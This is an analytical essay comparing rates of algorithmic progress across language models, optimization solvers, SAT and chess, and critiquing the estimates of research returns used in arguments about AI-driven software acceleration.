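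The middle three rows are Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates. AlphaCode is a DeepMind system for programming contests, and Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to demonstrate their scaling rule. The last row is the least controlled because Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models in each band of training compute and token use, and those models also differ in age and method.

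The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI used nine times as much training compute for gpt-oss-120b as for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model like the larger one and released on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla found that an extra token of reasoning raised the larger model's score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, about five times as much as the smaller model's. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token, but the larger one still scored higher at every token budget.

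He found diminishing returns in every case he examined, and in each release period scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark study, found the same flattening within individual models. Moving GPT 5.4 Pro from its high thinking setting to its highest added 0.012 on the study's ability scale, which is within the margin of error. Moving models from medium to high added 0.26 on average for logical reasoning but only about half that for world knowledge, presumably because longer thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model, where generating more answers is a better use of compute than further training only if the program that picks among them is good and the task is easy enough.

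A model can use run-time compute to look things up as well as to reason. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) gave a model access to its own training text while it answered, ranked the passages it retrieved and took a majority vote over several answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this improved the score as much as at least an 11-fold increase in pretraining compute. Like the 26-fold gain from rating 100 candidate answers, this figure excludes the extra compute the method uses for each answer.

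In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured both training and run-time compute. They had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off, then trained small models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to reason beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers, but the reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times longer. At equal compute, a larger model trained on plain answers usually did as well or better, and reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, mainly in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The comparison counts only the training compute used in the final fine-tuning. Including each model's pretraining would make the larger plain-answer models look worse.

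The exchange rate also depends on the kind of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimated from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more run-time compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about this figure, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites an experiment in which a better learning algorithm more than doubled the slope.

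*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) warns against treating a single comparison of training and run-time compute as a conversion factor, because the result depends on the tasks, the available models, the scoring method and the rules for counting operations. The evidence supports this, since a tenfold increase in training compute has matched anything from about a 3-fold to a 100-fold increase in run-time compute, and each measured rate stops applying where the curve flattens.

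### From a training saving to a cheaper token

A different kind of link needs no exchange of one compute for the other. If a new method reaches the old performance with less training, the model is often smaller, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. The size of this effect follows from the two formulas for a standard network, $6ND$ operations for training and $2N$ for each token at run time. Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $D = 20N$ gives

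$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{C/120}.$$

If cutting training compute by a factor of $k$ cuts both the number of parameters and the compute per token by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, then the 22,000-fold training gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies is equivalent to a run-time speedup of about 150. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstructed training gain of 3,360 is equivalent to a speedup of 58. Taking the square root also doubles the doubling time, from 8.4 months in Ho and colleagues' trend to about 17.

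The derivation assumes that the new method reduces parameters and training text by the same factor. Suppose instead that it makes each parameter worth $a$ old ones and each token of text worth $b$ old ones. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, reaching the old loss with the least training compute then takes $N/a$ parameters and $D/b$ tokens. The training gain is $k = ab$, but the run-time gain is only $a$. If the two factors are equal, a 100-fold training gain cuts run-time compute per token tenfold. If the gain comes entirely from better text, the developer trains a model of the same size on a hundredth of the text, and running it takes as much compute as before.

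Much recent progress has come from better text. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. The square root of their product would suggest a 6.7-fold run-time gain, but if better data reduces only the number of tokens needed, the run-time gain can't be more than 3.7-fold.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link further, because the $N$ in both formulas counts only the parameters active for each token. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. The larger model was trained with nine times the compute, so by the square-root rule it should need three times the operations per token, but the actual ratio is 1.4.

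When developers train small models far past the Chinchilla optimum, run-time compute falls by more than the factor of $\sqrt{k}$ that the rule predicts. Ruiloba Portilla finds that released models have been shrinking by about 42 per cent a year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size. Users benefit from the lower run-time compute, but part of the reduction comes from developers using extra training compute.

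Repeated sampling is another reason to train smaller models on more text. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fix the amount of run-time compute and let smaller models make more attempts. One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as ten through a 7-billion-parameter model. If the small model solves a problem on 20 per cent of attempts, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of solving it at least once. The gain can be smaller when problems vary in difficulty. If the model solves half the problems 40 per cent of the time and the other half never, its average is still 20 per cent, but ten attempts solve only about 50 per cent of the problems. Roberts and colleagues allowed for this variation and fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. The best models for repeated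 sampling were much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits tasks where a user can check the answers.

Longer outputs can cancel the saving. The compute for an answer is $2N$ multiplied by the number of tokens in it. A tenfold training gain cuts the compute per token by a factor of about 3.2 under the square-root rule, but if the new model also writes 5 to 20 times as many tokens, each answer takes 1.6 to 6.3 times as much compute as before.

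### Compute over a model's lifetime

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, as Chinchilla had, that goes on to process 10 trillion tokens for its users. Training takes

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.4\times10^{12}) \approx 5.9\times10^{23}$$

operations, and use takes

$$2 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.4\times10^{24}.$$

The total is about $2.0\times10^{24}$. If a new method cuts training tenfold and leaves the cost of use unchanged, the total falls to $1.46\times10^{24}$, a gain of 1.4. If the model also shrinks by $\sqrt{10}$, use takes only $4.4\times10^{23}$ operations and the total falls to $5.0\times10^{23}$, a gain of about 4. Repeating the calculation for other amounts of use gives the amortized gain, as it did for chess networks:

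| Tokens processed for users | Training's share of the old total | Gain, same cost per token | Gain, cost per token down by $\sqrt{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 98% | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| 1 trillion | 81% | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 trillion | 30% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 trillion | 4% | 1.04 | 3.3 |

The bottom row is realistic for a popular model. If 300 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would use about 110 trillion tokens a year. At that volume, a tenfold training gain is worth almost nothing unless it also reduces the compute needed to run the model.

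The same arithmetic shows when training past the optimum is worthwhile. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that matching Chinchilla with a tenth of the run-time compute takes 100 times the training compute. The extra training would take $5.8\times10^{25}$ operations and save $1.26\times10^{11}$ operations per token, so it would break even after about 460 trillion tokens. Smaller reductions in model size break even after far fewer tokens, because the extra training needed is small near the optimum and grows steeply away from it.

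Both versions of the tenfold gain hold performance fixed. A developer who uses the saved compute to train a better model of the same size does not reduce the compute needed per token. If the developer also increases the total training compute, the resulting model may need more compute per token.

### Measured falls in the cost of a fixed score

Prices are a direct but imperfect record of run-time cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold reduction.

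Part of any such fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. They then repeated the estimate for open-weight models alone, because any company can host these and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Finally, they removed a 30 per cent annual fall in the price of computation.

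| Annual fall in cost at a constant score | GPQA Diamond | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models of all kinds | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| The same, with cheaper hardware removed | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks because the 90 per cent intervals are wide, running from about 1.5 to 7 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 8 for maths. The result also depends on restricting the sample to models that offered the best score for their price. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA score didn't fall.

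A threefold fall a year is faster than the 1.6-fold that the square-root rule predicts from Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold yearly growth in training efficiency. Their data end before the price data begin, so progress may have sped up. But the price study also defines algorithmic progress broadly, including better training text, mixtures of experts and distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs). Mixtures of experts cut the cost per token without a matching cut in parameters, and distillation uses a large model's training compute to make a small one good. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also cite Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that the energy efficiency of models running on local computers improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8-fold a year, close to the square-root prediction, though energy is a different unit.

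Published rates vary so widely because they hold different things fixed:

| Study | What the cost is for | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models over time | A token | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | A token | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | A completed task | None |
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A score on a combined index | 73-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from a model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |

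Epoch AI published the widest range of estimates in March 2025, including a 40-fold annual fall in the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Those estimates don't account for reasoning models' longer outputs. A single model can distort even a benchmark-wide trend. Ruiloba Portilla's weighted average dropped from about 32,000-fold a year to 27-fold when he removed one score threshold dominated by the expensive first reasoning model.

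*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices across 3,208 models, so its figures describe the market rather than the cheapest option. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. His quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the measured fall.

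The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall over time. According to Epoch AI, scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Token use fell about ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. With the cost of the test held constant, GPQA scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast as usual.

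### The closest counterpart of a solver speedup

Solver speedups should arguably be compared with falling run-time cost. Both apply to every use and hold a result fixed, and in both cases the user can ignore what the developer spent beforehand. They are also measured in similar ways, since tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score is much like tracking a virtual best solver.

For both solvers and language models, gains were larger on harder tasks. Bixby's versions of CPLEX gained most on the models that had been hardest for the old ones. In the price data, the cost of scores in the highest GPQA band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium at first, so some of the early fall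 may come from shrinking profit margins rather than greater efficiency.

Training efficiency is a poorer match for run-time speedups. Without further assumptions, a user cannot infer from a 22,000-fold training gain how much compute an answer takes, and the square-root rule shows how much those assumptions matter.

There are good reasons to doubt the run-time measure, however. Solver speedups are measured in seconds on one machine, while most of these studies compare dollar prices, which also reflect margins, subsidies and newer chips. A benchmark score is also a weaker standard than a proven optimum, which is the same whichever program finds it. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

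The most serious difference is that part of the fall in run-time cost came from using more training compute, as developers distilled large models and trained small ones far past the compute-optimal point. In the amortization formula, this lowers the cost per use but raises the one-time cost. Solver developers make a similar exchange when they tune parameters on benchmark collections, but on a far smaller scale. Run-time cost is still the better counterpart to solver speedups, provided that the figure excludes the effects of hardware and profit margins and is reported with the extra training compute. Present evidence suggests a gain of roughly two- or threefold a year by this measure, rather than 13-fold.

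Open-weight models would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could run models from 2023 and 2026 on the same chip, count every operation each needs to reach a given score, and report the training compute separately. They would need to choose scores that the old models can reach, because on harder benchmarks an old model would stop improving below the target however many tokens it used, and there would be no ratio to calculate.

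## Tables that put the domains side by side

Most comparisons of software progress across fields repeat the same few figures from earlier writers, in several cases without the conditions that originally applied to them.

### One linear program, 43 million times faster

The best-known example comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin, had described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve as a linear program in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms, for a combined speedup of about 43 million.

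Nobody timed an 82-year run, of course. The numbers closely match a test in Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, a set of slides that gives times for three versions of CPLEX on one 2 GHz Pentium 4:

| Version | Year | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

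Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the council's starting time is probably a measured run on a newer computer, scaled up by an assumed hardware factor of 1,000. If so, the 43,000 is a true run-time speedup, but only for a single model with 1.6 million variables.

That model also gained far more than most. CPLEX's average speedup on LPs between 1988 and 2004 was about 3,300-fold, a doubling every 16 months, compared with every 12 months for the council's model. A reply on the discussion page *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* points out that the council introduced the model as "just one example". People tend to omit those words when they repeat the passage, as brianpeiris does in a post in *Algorithms Rule Performance*.

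### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked for a pattern across SAT, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. She described the work as a collection of first glances, and the domains are hard to compare, if only because their units differ. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo a year, Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year. Only her rates for SAT and mixed-integer programming are close to ratios of running times.

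In "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" (2013), Katja Grace found that some mixed-integer programming algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year. For SAT, she used 190,074 timings from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions and found that performance had improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. If performance means speed, SAT solvers doubled in speed every 5 to 14 years.

The SAT rate is probably too low for hard problems. For industrial and handcrafted problems, Grace compared the best times on instances that solvers completed in two consecutive competitions, which leaves out every problem that became solvable in between. Collections that researchers assembled afterwards showed much faster progress, but they have the opposite bias, because people tend to pick problems on which they know solvers have improved. She trusts competitions more for that reason, and advises readers to treat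 many of her estimates as optimistic.

### A 13-month doubling under the wrong heading

Hernandez and Brown took up Grace's comparison in 2020 and extended her data on mixed-integer programming. Under a heading about linear programming, they report that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a period in which Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500. The test problems were mixed-integer programs, which Hernandez and Brown incorrectly call a subset of linear programming. Linear programs are the subset, because they are mixed-integer programs in which no variable has to be an integer.

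A reader who saw only the heading would think LP solvers had improved about six times as fast as Koch and colleagues found. Most of this gap comes from the different periods measured, since LP solvers themselves doubled in speed every 16 months until 2004.

Bixby's cumulative speedup for the period, about 470,000, is the product of the average gains between successive versions. Hernandez and Brown instead describe the trend as based on the total time spent on all 1,892 problems, with unfinished runs counted as 30,000 seconds. That can't be right, because with times capped at 30,000 seconds, a speedup that large would have required the newest solver to average 0.06 seconds per problem. Hernandez and Brown do warn that the tester was the head of Gurobi and had a reason to show large gains.

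They put this trend beside their own figures for AI training, which show a doubling every 16 months for image classification, every 4 to 6 months for translation, every 4 months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The Go and Dota figures each come from a single research group over a year or less. From the whole collection, they suggest that an "algorithmic Moore's Law" may hold for optimization problems that attract heavy investment, but they leave the question open and note that these may be the problems on which progress was already likely.

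### The 2024 table, entry by entry

Erdil and colleagues assembled the table that later writers on AI research have used most. It has four rows, to which their separate estimate for Stockfish adds a fifth:

| Domain | Period | Doubling time | What became cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | Training compute |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | Training samples |
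| SAT | 1997–2018 | 2 years | Running time, by inference |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Running time |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 15 months | Running time, converted from Elo |

The vision figure is Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical estimate, not the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured.

The reinforcement learning figure comes from a 2021 study by Dorner of systems that learn to play Atari games. The study measures how much play a system needs to reach a given score. A new method can halve the amount of play and still use more compute if it does more calculation on each sample. The doubling time ranges from 10 to 18 months depending on the score, so 11 months is near the fast end.

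The SAT figure has the weakest basis. Fichte and colleagues wrote in their abstract that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this claim with the two-year doubling of Moore's law and entered a doubling time of two years. But the experiment by Fichte and colleagues did not measure a speedup, and the computers may have differed by less than the factor of about 1,000 that Moore's law implies over 20 years. Koch and colleagues found a factor of 20 between machines of similar ages. If software contributed as much as that, it doubled solver speed every 4.6 years, which is close to the fast end of Grace's range.

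The LP entry comes from Koch and colleagues' ninefold gain, calculated as $20/\log_2 9 = 6.3$ years. The study covers 2001 to 2020, and using 19 years instead of 20 would lower the result only slightly, to 6.0.

### From doubling times to returns on research

Erdil and colleagues collected these rates to estimate how much progress research effort buys. They use a model from the economist Charles Jones:

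$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $E$ is the research effort at a given time, and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how the growth rate scales with research effort. If $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

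When efficiency grows at a steady rate $g_A$ and effort at a steady rate $g_E$, the right side has to stay constant, so $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$. The returns to research effort are therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}.$$

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so $E = cA$ for some constant $c$, and the model becomes

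$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, the exponent $\lambda-\beta$ is positive, so growth speeds up as efficiency rises, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, work through a version with $\lambda = 1$, in which each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the previous one. That is 35 per cent longer if $r = 0.7$ and 37 per cent shorter if $r = 3$.

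Erdil and colleagues obtained these estimates:

| Domain | Central estimate of $r$ | 90% interval | Simple ratio $g_A/g_E$ | Growth of research input per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.66 | 46% |
| SAT | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.17 | 8% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.51 | 7% |

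(The interval for chess follows from the published standard error of 0.15. The last column, except for chess, follows from dividing each domain's growth rate by its simple ratio.)

The table shows why $r$ is a better basis for comparison than a doubling time. Efficiency in computer vision grew about eight times as fast as in linear programming, but the number of researchers grew about nine times as fast, so the simple ratios are nearly equal.

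Chess is the only row with a detailed history. It uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, with the number of tests on Fishtest as the research input. The simple ratio gives 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value, because it is reliable only when both series grow steadily or $\lambda$ is large, and the fitted $\lambda$ is 0.39. Including an effect of research input makes the model slightly better on held-out data.

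Each of the other four rows is based on a single growth rate. Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide prior distribution for $r$, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it once. They measured research input by counting the people who published papers under a given topic. This measure is doubtful for linear programming, because many of the gains came from engineers at a few software companies, and a paper on the topic may only apply an existing solver.

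### How much the entries can move

SAT is the only domain whose whole interval lies above 1, yet its doubling time has the least evidence behind it. The simple ratio shows how much depends on the choice of figure. This table keeps the growth of research input at 8 per cent a year for SAT and 7 per cent for the rest:

| Figure for efficiency | Doubling time | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, from Moore's law | 2 years | 4.2 |
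| SAT competitions, 15% a year | 5 years | 1.7 |
| SAT competitions, 5% a year | 14 years | 0.6 |
| LP, since about 2001 | 6.3 years | 1.5 |
| LP, 1988–2004 | 16 months | 7 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 1991–2012 | 13 months | 9 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, because research input may have grown at a different rate in those years. Even so, the choice among published figures for one field can change $r$ by a factor of five or more, and for SAT it determines whether $r$ is above or below 1.

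Erdil and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the doubling times coarse averages over a large class of problems, and note that progress was much faster on some SAT instances. They also warn that software gains can be larger for large applications than for small ones, in which case no single $A$ describes them. One data point per domain is too few to check whether the model fits. Their choice of prior may also lower the estimate of $r$ when measured progress is slow. In chess, people may put more effort into an engine when progress looks promising, so effort could be partly a result of progress.

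### Which efficiency the argument needs

The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so $A$ has to be run-time efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 study, notes that its vision estimate concerns training efficiency and its reinforcement-learning estimate concerns sample efficiency, so neither fits the model exactly. The estimates for chess, SAT and linear programming do measure run-time efficiency, but for programs that have little in common with a language model.

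One can convert a training figure to a run-time figure if run-time efficiency $R$ is a power of training efficiency, $R = A^s$. The growth rate of $R$ is then $s$ times that of $A$ for the same research effort, so $r$ is also multiplied by $s$. For language models, Chinchilla scaling suggests that a training saving of $k$ becomes a run-time saving of $\sqrt{k}$, so $s = 1/2$ and $r$ is halved. Applying this to the vision estimate lowers it from 1.4 to 0.7, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.2. A training-based $r$ would have to exceed 2 before the loop accelerated.

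Whether halving is right depends on the kind of progress. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates in image classification, which would leave the vision estimate almost unchanged. For language models, Eth and Davidson accept the square-root argument for methods that work by making models smaller. But they add that other techniques, such as distillation and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely), mainly reduce run-time compute, and they conclude that training and run-time efficiency probably grow at about the same rate. The price studies partly support this, although some of the run-time gain they found came from extra training compute, which a fixed stock of chips would have to supply.

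The same rule applies to the chess estimate, which depends on the conversion from Elo. Replacing the converted growth rate of 55 per cent a year with the 43 per cent from direct blitz matches would lower $r$ from 0.83 to about 0.65. Applying the faster rate from 60-second games between Stockfish 14 and 17 to the whole series would raise $r$ to about 1.3. Chess has the best data of the five domains, but changing the time control can still move its estimate from below 1 to above 1.

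### How later writers use the estimates

Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because of its data, and considers a software-driven acceleration plausible but not strongly supported. Eth and Davidson prefer the vision estimate from the same figures. They consider chess, SAT and linear programming less relevant because these do not rely on deep learning. This is not quite right for chess, since the Stockfish data include the jump in 2020, when the engine gained a neural network.

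Eth and Davidson rely mainly on language models to estimate the speed of progress. They take a training estimate of about 8 months and a run-time estimate of about 4 months, and settle on 6 months for both. The run-time estimate comes from prices, so it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, although they think software accounts for most of it. Using one rate for both also hides the distinction that matters for the feedback loop, because the two quantities may grow at different rates.

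Eth and Davidson also estimate $r$ for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year for problems of size one billion, and computing jobs and degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Eth and Davidson divide the first rate by the second to get an $r$ of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution. One reason to agree is that the result depends on the assumed problem size, and falls to about 2 with Sherry and Thompson's median for size one million and about 0.9 with their median for size one thousand.

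Eth and Davidson then allow up to a doubling of $r$ for improvements made after pretraining and for faster thinking, and plausibly another doubling for new capabilities. Their best guess is that $r$ is between 1 and 4. Raising the numerator this way is reasonable only if the number of researchers behind the additional gains did not grow faster than the number already counted. Work on post-training grew from almost nothing in a few years, so its research input may have grown much faster. Tadepalli's later central estimate for run-time efficiency, 1.07, is near the bottom of their range.

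The simple model also treats research as pure thinking. Epoch AI points out that progress may need compute for testing ideas too, and better software may not reduce that need much. Suppose that effective research input is the square root of labour times experimental compute. If AI systems double the labour while experimental compute stays fixed, research input rises only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and $r$ has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. Of the five central estimates of $r$, only the one for SAT is above 2.

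### Whether to pool the domains at all

Christiano defended studying chess on the grounds that similar returns in several fields would be evidence about neural networks too. This is also an argument for pooling domains. In the discussion of his chess experiment, he added that if such returns turned out to be rare, he would doubt that they could last in AI, even after seeing them there for the first few orders of magnitude.

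This is an argument from base rates about returns to research. It is no reason to expect different fields to have the same doubling time, because their research efforts may be growing at very different speeds.

Another participant in the same discussion objected to the choice of fields. Chess has a long, consistent record because its progress was slow and steady, so anyone who picks fields with good records will find steady progress. In other problems, a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, and in some, the basic solution dates from the early days of computing and nearly all later gains came from hardware. The participant also considered the boundary of the comparison class arbitrary, because chess programs count as AI, factoring programs as mathematics and sorting programs as computer science largely because different university departments work on them.

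Sherry and Thompson's survey supports the objection. They did not choose fields for their famous gains, and the rates they found varied so much that a base rate drawn from them is extremely wide. Christiano's argument still holds, since a wide base rate is better than none, but it can't support a figure as precise as 1.1 or 1.4. Starting the linear-programming record in 1988 removes the apparent pattern in the simple ratios for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming, which are otherwise all close to 1.5.

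### Did hardware and algorithms contribute equally?

Grace's rule of thumb has since become a common claim, that software and hardware have contributed about equally in field after field. Because the two gains multiply, the natural way to test it is to count doublings:

| Comparison | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software's share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST's linear program, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% |
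| LPs, 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 1991–2017 | 4,300 | 1.3 million | 63% |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 11 | 44 | 61% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13, 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | 63% |

The hardware gain in the fourth row follows from a comparison Bixby gave his audience. He estimated that 2017 software on a 1991 computer would solve a mixed-integer program about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 computer. Dividing his software gain of 1.3 million by 300 gives a hardware gain of about 4,300.

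Counting doublings compresses large differences, which limits how far the six shares, all between 42 and 63 per cent, can confirm the claim. The software gain was 43 times the hardware gain for PCAST's model and less than half the hardware gain for Koch and colleagues' LPs. Those ratios differ by a factor of nearly 100, but the shares differ by only 19 percentage points.

The hardware gains also come from different methods. Koch and colleagues measured a factor of 20 over 19 years, whereas Moore's law would have given about 720. Using 720 instead lowers the software share for LPs from 42 to 25 per cent. The image-classification row uses Moore's law, so its software share is not strictly comparable with theirs.

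For games, Grace attributed to software whatever improvement hardware did not account for, so her result depends heavily on how much a hardware doubling is worth. Suppose that chess programs gain 50 Elo a year and hardware doubles every two years. If each doubling adds 30 Elo, as in Stockfish 8's longest searches, hardware accounts for 15 of the 50 points and software for the other 70 per cent. If each doubling adds 100 Elo, which is also within the measured range, hardware accounts for the entire gain.

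Such a split is easy to get wrong. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, a participant credited software with 700 Elo over eight years and hardware with 375, and rounded this to a 70:30 split. The participant attributed the 375 points to 400 times more compute at 70 Elo per doubling. But a factor of 400 is 8.6 doublings, worth about 600 Elo, which makes the software share 54 per cent. With the eightfold hardware gain that Hippke later used for 2013 to 2021, the software share would be 77 per cent.

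The SAT entry in the 2024 table isn't independent evidence that hardware and software contribute equally, because it matches Moore's law by construction. In the original experiment, software accounted for 27 to 84 per cent of the gain in solved problems. Grace's physics simulations are also weak evidence, because their authors selected them to show gains from software.

For AI training, software's share of progress depends on what counts as hardware. Hernandez and Brown put the growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 at 300,000-fold, and use a 25-fold gain from algorithms over the same period. Software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the combined doublings. But most of the growth in compute came from buying more chips and running them in parallel, so software's share would be much larger if only faster chips counted as hardware.

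Even where hardware and software gains are similar in size, they may not be independent. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which later make software more efficient. If so, part of the software gain is also due to better hardware, and past returns to research would overstate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.
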